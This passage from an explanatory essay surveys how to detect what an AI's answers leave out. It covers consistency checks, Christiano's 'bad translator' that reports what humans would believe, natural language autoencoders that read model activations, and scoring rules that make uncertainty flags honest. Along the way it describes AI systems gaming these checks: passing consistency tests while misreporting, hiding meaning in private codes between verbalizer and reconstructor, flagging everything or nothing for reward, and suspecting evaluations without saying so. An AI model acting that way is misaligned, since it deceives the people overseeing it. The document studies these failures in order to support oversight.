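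A short calculation gives a limit on how common they can be. If the word fails for a fraction p of patients, the chance that n random patients all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore have shown up at least once with a probability of about 95 per cent. For other numbers of cases, the 95 per cent limit is roughly

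p < 3/n

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To get the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the clinic needs 3,000 patients without a failure. One failure among 300 raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The limit applies only to patients drawn in the same way as those in the test. Testing 300 patients during a spring without an outbreak provides little evidence about how the flag would perform in one. If those patients come from only 60 households, they also provide less evidence than 300 patients from separate households would, because families fall ill together.

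If a flag allows for some failures, the clinic has to count them. Suppose the answerer says that "sick" misleads in about 1 case in 90. If that rate is right, one misled patient among 90 random patients would be no surprise, but four or more would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. Four would therefore give the clinic good reason to reject the flag.

These tests need an outcome that the asker can recognise. Often there isn't one, such as when the question is whether a camera feed is genuine. In those cases, people can check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

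### Change the situation and ask again

Christiano has suggested a condition that a good concept mapping c should meet. Let t be a change that people can describe in ordinary words, such as turning a camera slightly to the left. Let f′ be the rule for what t does to a state s′ of the answerer's model, and f the rule for what it does to a state of the asker's model. Then

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

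The two sides are the two routes that define the abstraction error, with t as the intervention. But here, a mismatch is a reason to suspect the translation.

Suppose thieves have taken the diamond from the vault and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. A bad translator reports whatever a person would believe after watching the video, so it reports that the diamond is there. If someone then turns the camera until the edge of the photograph is visible, the bad translator reports a fake. The two routes disagree, because in the asker's model turning a camera doesn't make a diamond vanish. A good translator reports the theft both before and after the camera turns.

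Christiano finds this appealing but hasn't seen how to make anything like it work. Nobody can write down f′, which describes how turning a camera changes the answerer's internal states, so a system would have to learn it. Christiano thinks it is very hard to learn any such rule except by using the bad translation to apply human expectations to those states. The bad translation would then meet the condition too, because the test would be comparing human expectations with themselves.

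People can avoid learning f′ by making the change in the world or in the question and asking again, which requires only the AI's answers. But this method covers only changes that people can make or describe, and it won't expose a fake that passes every test they try.

Flags allow similar checks. The stated error of ½mv² should grow with the probe's speed, and it shouldn't change if the asker switches from kilograms to pounds. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes another test, in which one model acts as both generator and evaluator for a concept and is scored on how often the two roles agree. An asker could adapt this by requesting descriptions of ten patients for whom "sick" would mislead, then presenting each description in a new conversation and asking whether "sick" fits. If the answerer says yes for any of them, it was wrong at least once.

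### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. People can't tell whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right. But if a position has no pawns and no castling, any beginner can see that rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation.

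Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 200,000 such positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent and by more than 0.75 in 0.02 per cent. Another check was to play the move Leela recommended, which should leave its evaluation about the same. In one position from a master-level game, this cut Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 per cent to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

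The worst failures on rotated boards were about 1 in 5,000, so a test of 300 random positions would have had only a 6 per cent chance of including one. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. With Leela at a stronger setting, changes above 0.75 made up 0.09 per cent of the positions from this search, compared with 0.01 per cent of random ones. Changes above 0.05 were less common in the search, at 8.9 per cent compared with 15 per cent of random positions, but the search is still the better choice if the tester cares about large errors.

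Strengthening the engine with eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

These results are encouraging for testers, but the experiment revealed only bad evaluations. It involved no translation loss, because "winning" means the same thing in Leela's evaluations as it does to its users.

### Consistent and wrong

Newer experiments on language models show how much a consistency test can miss. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models 3,091 pairs of logic problems, each built so that both problems had the same answer. For instance, one problem might say "All birds can fly" and the other "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Each model contradicted itself on between 20.8 and 29.4 per cent of the pairs. The researchers audited 360 of these contradictions, using another language model for the first screening, and attributed only 5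 to the test itself.

Because these problems came with known answers, the researchers could also count the errors that the test missed. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the pairs divide up like this:

| How GPT-5.2 answered | Both right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 53.6% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |

When the model reasoned step by step, 22 per cent of the pairs that passed the consistency test were wrong. Reasoning made the model more accurate but also made it contradict itself more often, so a tester who looked only at contradictions would have preferred the less accurate version, the one without reasoning.

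Repeating the same question reveals even less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports models' results on the American law school admission test, with five attempts per question. The strongest models made few errors, and they repeated those errors in all five attempts. Taking the majority answer corrected GPT-5 on only 18 of 1,037 questions.

The choice of check also matters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten checks with forecasters' accuracy once the outcomes were known. One check tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to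 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly worse on the news questions. Part of any positive correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove one or two kinds of contradiction. It became more consistent on those checks but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster answering 50 per cent to every question passes three of the ten checks. Attaching "this may be slightly inaccurate" to every answer would be just as consistent and about as uninformative.

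Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing inconsistency in training. If two situations are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a translator that reports tampering only there looks suspicious. They worry that a bad translator could learn to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. They suspect that some strategy for passing the checks always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. This strategy might also take little work, because the amount depends mostly on how complicated the human model is, and that doesn't grow as the AI improves. They call this argument far from watertight. If testers choose sets of questions at random, a bad translator has to handle an enormous number of combinations, and honest translation may be less work.

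### Can human labels guarantee anything further out?

Another hope is to train the translator on cases that people can label and demand a guarantee for the cases they can't. *Automated ontology identification* would be a method for finding such a translator without anyone understanding the AI's model. Alignment researchers who analysed this idea proposed two requirements. The translator must never say yes when the true answer is no, although it may say no when the true answer is yes. It must also correctly say yes in at least one case outside the narrow set that people labelled.

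The researchers argue that these modest-sounding requirements together imply far too much. If the translator's new yes can't be wrong, people can add it to the labels and run the method again to get another. As long as the method works at every step, the process ends only when the translator gets every case right. A narrow set of labels would then determine how a human concept applies everywhere, including in situations nobody has imagined.

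The researchers find this hard to believe because how a concept extends to new cases depends on what people want from it. Suppose a surgical robot could rebuild a dog as its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored. A translator needs some information about what people value to treat "healthy" with caution but not "in the vault", yet the labels covered only plain facts. The researchers hoped to turn this argument into a proof of impossibility but didn't find one.

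Readers of the argument raised several objections:

- Endless improvement needn't reach every case. A program that sorts essays by topic could learn to ignore one space at the end of an essay, then two, then three, without ever learning to sort a new kind of essay. One of the researchers agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases.
- The assumption that the method works at every step is very strong, and it may be the real source of the strange conclusion. Labels that a system produces for itself can't add information that the original labels lacked. The researchers replied that the repeated steps might only be drawing out what the original labels already contained, but they doubted that those labels contained enough.
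- No translator will be perfectly reliable. If each extension has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, and the chances are independent, 100 extensions have only a 37 per cent chance of introducing none.
- A translator could answer "ambiguous" in odd cases, or become less confident as it moves away from the labelled ones. One of the researchers welcomed the second suggestion.

The last objection amounts to a proposal for flags, and it seems the most useful one. It doesn't solve the problem of the mirrored dog, though, because the translator still has to distinguish mirroring a dog, which takes it far from the labelled cases, from turning it around, which doesn't. People who test a flag with their own labels can estimate how often it fails on cases like the ones they labelled, but they can't use those labels to certify it for mirrored dogs.

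### Cheap truth

Correct answers don't prove that the translation is right, even within the labelled cases. A translator works like a dictionary from human words to parts of the AI's model, and many dictionaries can make the same sentences true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has at least one interpretation that makes them all true. Training that rewards only agreement with labels doesn't favour the interpretation people intended over others that fit the labels equally well.

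This could happen with the Newtonian asker's word "mass". If all the labels come from everyday speeds, they fit "rest mass" and "momentum divided by speed" equally well. They also fit "rest mass below a tenth of the speed of light, and zero above it". More labels from everyday speeds would rule out none of the three definitions.

More varied labels and a preference for simple translators should eliminate absurd dictionaries, such as one that links "diamond" to the AI's representation of eggs. But a translator could predict what the labeller would say and then build an interpretation that makes it true, which would let it pass any number of new tests set by the same labeller. To expose it, the tester needs a case where the labeller is wrong and the tester knows it.

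### Planting a loss

Experimenters could create such cases by choosing askers who know less than the experimenters do. In 1763 nobody knew that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an AI plans to turn the jadeite in a vault into nephrite. If someone from 1763 asks whether the jade will still be there, "yes" is consistent with every label people of the time could provide. Modern experimenters know what the answer leaves out, so they can check whether the AI flags it.

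A full test might use an invented world, so that the answerer can't recite a textbook. The experimenters write the world's detailed rules, including hidden bacteria, and train the answerer on detailed data about it. The askers know only words such as "sick" and "well". For every question, the experimenters calculate in advance whether the coarse answer would lead an asker to a wrong prediction, then compare the results with the answerer's flags.

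The test must include plenty of questions where the translation loses nothing, or an answerer could get full marks by flagging everything. The earlier advice to distrust "sick" for recent travellers catches 80 per cent of the misleading cases and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the others. Experimenters should report both rates and separately check whether the size or boundary stated in a flag is right.

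No published experiment seems to have tested flags in this way. Méloux and colleagues came close with their deliberately broken explanations, but their experiment had no asker and no flags. A related proposal is to train an answerer on replies that experts give as if they were talking to someone from the past.

An answerer that flags all 50 planted losses could still miss up to about 6 per cent of losses of that kind, by the rule of three. Experimenters can plant only the kinds of loss they understand, and a superhuman model may contain others. I would still run this test first, because it is the only one here that measures flags directly.

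### A second AI that looks for failures

Searching for counterexamples takes skill and patience, so it makes sense to give the job to another AI. Paleka and colleagues suggest an adversarial agent that picks consistency checks a forecaster is likely to fail. Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, so that the person can withhold a doubtful label. They expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict events, the truth about them and what people will believe.

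The critic should name a case and an outcome that the asker can check: "The answerer says that 'sick' is reliable for this patient. The word suggests that her family will be fine, but all of them will be ill by Friday." The asker doesn't have to trust the critic, because they can check on Friday whether the family is ill. If the critic finds nothing, the asker learns much less. The rule of three gives no limit here, since the critic didn't choose its cases at random.

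The critic may also overlook the same translation losses as the answerer. Suppose each overlooks 5 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only 0.25 per cent, but if they overlook the same losses, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found that all six of their models had the most trouble with the same two kinds of change: rewording the conclusion and replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols. That suggests related weaknesses, though it doesn't show that the models failed on the same problems.

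Comparing the two AIs' answers helps only when they disagree. If they give different answers to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so at least one AI has 10 or more wrong answers. If they agree on all 100, they could both be wrong on every question. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) makes the general point that logical consistency can't reveal the correct answers when the answer key is unknown.

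Experimenters could use planted losses to measure how often the answerer and the critic miss the same ones. Say the answerer fails to flag 40 of 400 planted losses, and the critic, working alone, misses 10 per cent of the 400. If their misses were unrelated, the critic would miss about 4 of the answerer's 40. If it misses 30, the experimenters should look for a critic with different training before they treat a lack of objections as evidence that the answerer flagged every loss.

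## Can a model's internal states show what a translation left out?

People who test a flag from outside see only the answerer's replies, but the answerer's developers can also record its activations. If the answerer has worked out which bacteria Alice carries, its activations should hold some trace of this even when it answers only that she is sick.

Nobody can read thousands of numbers directly, so the activations need translating too. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for translating an activation into English and then turning the English back into numbers. Any difference from the original numbers is information lost in the process, but it is not necessarily a measurement of translation loss.

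### A round trip through English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder made from two modified copies of the model being studied. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, and here the compressed form is a few short passages of English.

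1. The model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one word, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The *verbalizer* receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and produces ĥ, its guess at the original numbers.
4. The squared distance between h and ĥ trains both copies. The reconstructor learns to guess closer to h. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that lead to better guesses.

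At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it hasn't been trained on inputs where an activation takes the place of a word. The researchers therefore give both copies a *warm start*. They have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model's internal state would represent at the end of each, then train the copies on those guesses. Later training includes a penalty for departing from this style. Nothing else keeps the descriptions readable, and in some early runs without a warm start they turned into garbled text while the score kept rising.

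That score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why the remainder isn't lost meaning

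When the FVE is 0.7, some of the missing 30 per cent is what the two copies haven't yet learned to write down or rebuild, and some is due to the limit on the length of a description. Training roughly doubled the score, which shows how much it depends on what the copies have learned. The missing 30 per cent therefore isn't a measure of how much of the model's meaning can't be put into English.

FVE also gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what matters. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One records the topic and style of the text, with a variance of 99, and the other records which bacteria Alice carries, with a variance of 1. A description that covers only topic and style scores 0.99, while one that covers only the bacteria, which is what her doctor needs to know, scores 0.01.

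Some useful information doesn't affect the score at all, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1, equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Without a description, a reconstructor might guess east. Its squared error is then 0, 2, 2 or 4, which averages 2. If a description halves the possibilities by narrowing the direction to east or west, the error is 0 or 4, which still averages 2. No other guess of length 1 has a lower average error.

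Comparing scores between models is risky as well. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of how much they revealed. The models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself.

### Editing a rhyme

The best evidence that the descriptions contain real information comes from editing them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, then scaled up the difference and added it to the model's real activation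 at that point.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the real activation with the rebuilt one had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked in the older Haiku 3.5.

A second experiment avoids the concern that pushing a model towards "mouse" may just make it say "mouse". The prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing only "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers much more often. However, the setting was fragile, and the effect didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

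Descriptions of a model's internal states can also reveal things that its replies leave out. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, it never expressed that suspicion. The same method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

### Right theme, wrong details

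Many of the specific claims in these descriptions are false. When Opus 4.6 read about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. About 64 per cent of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent for particular people or things and 24 per cent for finer details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for repeated themes and checking them by other methods.

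Lek and colleagues had another language model check every claim in the descriptions against the text. For the four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims lacked support or contradicted the text. One text said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a reader model that saw only the descriptions classified the texts by topic, sentiment and other properties with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

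They then retrained autoencoders for three open models and tracked them during training. An index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Because the index includes writing faults, these correlations don't show how closely unsupported claims alone follow FVE. Unsupported content rose by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate in the Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or the counting method.

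Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the blur. In the arrow example, a blurred arrow might point roughly north-east. The description "east or west" would then be rewarded because it rules out north. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims, though most were still unsupported, and the descriptions stayed about as informative. The share fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 per cent for Gemma and from 81 to 73 per cent for Apertus.

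These checks compare each claim with what the model read, which is a problem for flags when the model infers something the text doesn't state. If the answerer reads about Alice's cough and correctly infers a particular strain of bacteria, a description that names the strain would count as a confabulation because the text doesn't support it, even though the doctor needs to know the strain.

### Picking out a state or describing it

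*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough to identify the activation, not that what it says about the activation is true.

Suppose a description contains two claims. The first is that apologetic words such as "sorry" trigger the state, and the second is that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt numbers. A description can therefore score well even if it is wrong about what the model is doing.

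Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Deleting false claims that were close to the subject also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth, and that deleting true claims hurts more because they tend to be the closest. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

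They are similarly cautious about the findings on models suspecting that they are being tested. Some internal state differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but it could be either a belief that a test is under way or just a record that the prompt looks artificial.

Training a verbalizer on false descriptions is a direct way to test the objection. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers told Claude to make every statement in its warm-start descriptions false. They then trained the autoencoder as usual, and another Claude model judged how many of its claims were true of the text:

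| Warm-start descriptions | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same score, though one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder warm-started on only the final paragraph of each description, which is about that last word, scored 0.67.

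Training did remove some nonsense. When every warm-start description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the text can still help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove them. These results come from one small model with a short training run, and the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often.

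### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed, one by one, 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen verbalizer and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2 per cent of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the method often misses information that is there. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the method recovered it only 28 per cent of the time.

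Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared pairs of descriptions by having the reconstructor rebuild an activation from each and checking which result was closer to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description gave the closer result in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative differed from it in one claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it gave the closer result only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval, 47 to 73 per cent). Changing one claim increased the angular error by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

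Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the claims from the released Qwen verbalizer were unsupported. Many of the edits in both experiments may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect that to make the reconstruction worse. The results still show that nobody can use the score to identify the false claims in a description.

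The verbalizer and reconstructor can also score well by using a private code. If the verbalizer always writes "blue" when a hat is red, and the reconstructor learns to read "blue" as red, the reconstruction is good even though the description is false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on invented stories, where the truth was known exactly, and such false wording developed in all five standard runs. Switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions exposed the code. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims still affected it.

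The released Qwen autoencoder shows little sign of such codes. When an outside model reworded its descriptions, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1 per cent as far as it would if the description were replaced with one from a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing the Claude descriptions, or translating them into French, lowered FVE only slightly.

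Denamganaï's proposed remedy is to train and test descriptions against rivals that differ in a single claim. Šekrst and Geld want separate fields for what identifies a state and what explains it. Each explanation would be marked as a hypothesis until someone has edited the explanation, changed the model's activation to match, and seen the predicted change in behaviour. They would also publish the error rate on claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the rate on claims that people can't. That seems a sensible default, though the rate on uncheckable claims could be lower.

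Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study by adding simple readouts during training. These must be able to recover certain chosen facts from the activations, so those facts stay easy to find. In a small language model, a separate readout then ranked true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to score well while lying, the figures were 95 per cent with RECAP and 51 per cent, roughly chance, without it. However, because somebody has to choose the facts in advance, RECAP could keep "carries this strain" readable if the developers have heard of the strain, but not a concept that only the answerer has.

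### The activation or the text?

A description might also be true without revealing anything about the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on facts such as a country's currency. When Llama 3.1 was both the model under study and the describer, LIT answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38 per cent. Llama 3.1 also answered 64 per cent correctly when given only the original text and the question, without activations.

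They then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. The model learned the attributes, but describers that hadn't seen the biographies got none of the answers right from its activations. In the reverse test, where only the describer knew the biographies, it still gave the "right" answers between 12 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the question. It was therefore reporting its own knowledge as if it came from the other model.

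Natural language autoencoders do better on a similar test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models. Each version learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The three versions then processed the same prompts, which contained none of these words. Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the right secret at 12 to 25 per cent of token positions, and one of the other two secrets at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

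Common words in a description need more care. In a related experiment, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of Qwen models that were hiding some other word. So a description that mentions bacteria would mean little until someone had counted how often descriptions of healthy patients mention them too.

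Developers could question a model's internal states more directly with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They could ask, "Does the model think Alice's family will fall ill?" But the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction, and that the oracles confidently made things up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. An oracle may also fail to report particular concepts that are present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

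*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the oracle's job between two models. One reconstructs the text behind an activation, and the other answers questions from that reconstruction alone. People can therefore read the reconstruction and see whether it is too vague ("an award ceremony was held") or includes an invented date. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised accuracy by up to 17.1 percentage points on the gist of a text and 9.3 points on details, but in that best case more than a third of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is also meant to recover what the model read, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave out the strain that the answerer inferred from Alice's cough, which was never in the text.

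### What the score could add to a flag

FVE is an average over many activations, but a flag concerns one answer. Developers could instead compare the reconstruction error for that answer with the errors for routine ones, much as toxicologists use leverage to spot an unusual chemical:

> A written description of the answerer's internal state accounted for less of that state than such descriptions do for 19 out of 20 routine questions. This answer may leave out more than usual. The check can't show what is missing or whether it matters to you.

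An unusually large error could also mean that the autoencoder's training data included no cases like this one, which would still be a reason for caution.

This warning is about the description, but the asker sees only the reply. To get closer to measuring translation loss, developers could reconstruct the activation twice, once from the full description and once from the reply, "Alice is sick". If the first reconstruction is much more accurate, the description contains information that the reply lacks. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the reconstructor would first need training on short replies.

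The omitted part could still be harmless, like the diamond's exact coordinates. The rhyme experiment suggests a way to find out. Developers could remove the difference between the two rebuilt activations from the real activation and ask again about Alice's household. If the forecast falls from 85 to 20 per cent, the reply left out something important. If the forecast doesn't change, they have learned little, because the edit may have failed, as it did about half the time in the rhyme experiment.

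The length of the descriptions limits how many positions anyone can describe. Each Claude description runs to about 500 tokens, or word fragments, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors looking for a known threat can describe far fewer. On three of their four datasets, describing 5 per cent of positions, chosen by where they fall in the conversation, kept about 96 per cent of the success rate. The same positions may not work for a flag, which has to catch omissions that nobody has thought of.

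A good score should not cancel a warning from another source or be used in a flag as evidence that the description is true. The autoencoder that started from false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, even though fewer than 1 in 100 of its claims were true. If the description is that Alice's family will be ill by Friday, the doctor should treat it as a lead and visit them.

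## How could an answerer game its flags, and which rewards discourage it?

An answerer may know exactly what its translation leaves out and still not report it. What it reports depends on what earned rewards in training, and under many simple rules, useless flags earn high rewards:

| Failure | Example | Reward that encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | "This may be inexact" on every answer | Credit for each loss caught, with no charge for false alarms |
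| Flagging nothing | "Alice is sick", with no mention of her household | Ratings from askers who like confident answers |
| Bounds too wide to be wrong | "Between 0 and 10³⁰ joules" | Credit whenever the truth is inside the bound |
| Flags on trivial points | A warning that the probe's mass leaves out the dust on it | Credit for each true flag, however little it matters |
| Showing only convenient readings | Giving only the rest mass to someone who hopes the mass hasn't changed | Approval from askers who hear what they expected |

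Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lossy. An answerer that flags all 1,000 catches every lossy one, but only 10 per cent of its flags are right, and they don't help the asker decide which answers to distrust. An answerer that flags nothing makes the right choice for 90 per cent of the answers, so it looks good if accuracy is the only measure.

Language models already face a similar incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests of accuracy reward guessing. Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares the models to students facing a hard exam. They consider a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the answerer's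 confidence is above t.

The same rule could apply to flags. A sound answer without a flag earns 1 point, any flagged answer earns 0, and a lossy answer without a flag loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points if t is 0.9. In the example, an answerer that flags everything scores 0. An answerer that flags nothing also scores 0, because it gains 900 points on sound answers and loses 900 on lossy ones. An answerer that flags only the 100 lossy answers scores 900.

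### Flagging what people already expect

Somebody has to decide which answers were lossy, and if people decide, an answerer can do well by predicting their judgement. Christiano calls the general form of this failure *HumanAnswer*:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Here P is the asker's own model of the world, so this is the bad translator that reports whatever a person would believe after watching the video ω.

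Training might produce HumanAnswer because it could be simpler than the intended answer. HumanAnswer requires a description of how people interpret what they see, whereas the intended answer requires the concept mapping c, which may be very complicated. Christiano isn't confident that HumanAnswer is simpler, but thinks it plausible enough to worry about.

A flagging version would flag any translation that a person with the same evidence would expect to be poor. If the reviewers are physicists, it would flag "mass" at 0.6c. It wouldn't flag an ordinary cough caused by unusual bacteria, or a video in which a photograph has replaced the diamond. The reviewers would give it full marks, because they expect poor translations in the same cases.

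Christiano considers having AI helpers gather more evidence until predicting what people would conclude from all of it takes more work than translating honestly. But the helpers might build sensors that people can't interpret without the AI, and a system might find a shortcut that ignores the details of how the helpers work. He guesses that this approach will either solve the problem completely or give honest translation only a modest advantage.

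### Scoring a probability

Suppose for now that the truth comes out later. The answerer can then attach a probability to each answer instead of a plain flag, and we can grade that probability with a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, the answerer gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

The best-known example is the *Brier score*. If q is the stated probability that an answer is lossy, and a is 1 if it turns out to be lossy and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

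(q − a)²

A lower score is better. If the answerer believes the probability is p and reports q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Its report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. An answerer that believes 60 per cent and reports 10 per cent therefore adds 0.25 to its expected score.

These are the average scores for the 1,000 answers:

| What the answerer reports | Brier score |
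|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.90 |
| 0% for every answer | 0.10 |
| 10% for every answer | 0.09 |
| 60% for 150 answers, of which 90 are lossy, and 1% for the rest | 0.046 |

An answerer that can't tell good translations from bad ones is being honest if it reports 10 per cent every time, but it has to tell them apart to do much better.

Squaring the distance between q and a is important. If the score were the plain distance, reporting 10 per cent for every answer would give an average penalty of 0.18, while reporting 0 would give only 0.10. An answerer with honest doubts would then score better by hiding them.

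### Scoring a bound

An error bound or an interval needs a different score. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, point out that infinitely wide intervals always contain the truth, so the share of intervals that do, called *coverage*, can't be the only measure. They use the *Winkler interval score*, which charges for width as well. For an interval from L to U that should contain the true value y with probability 1 − α, the cost is

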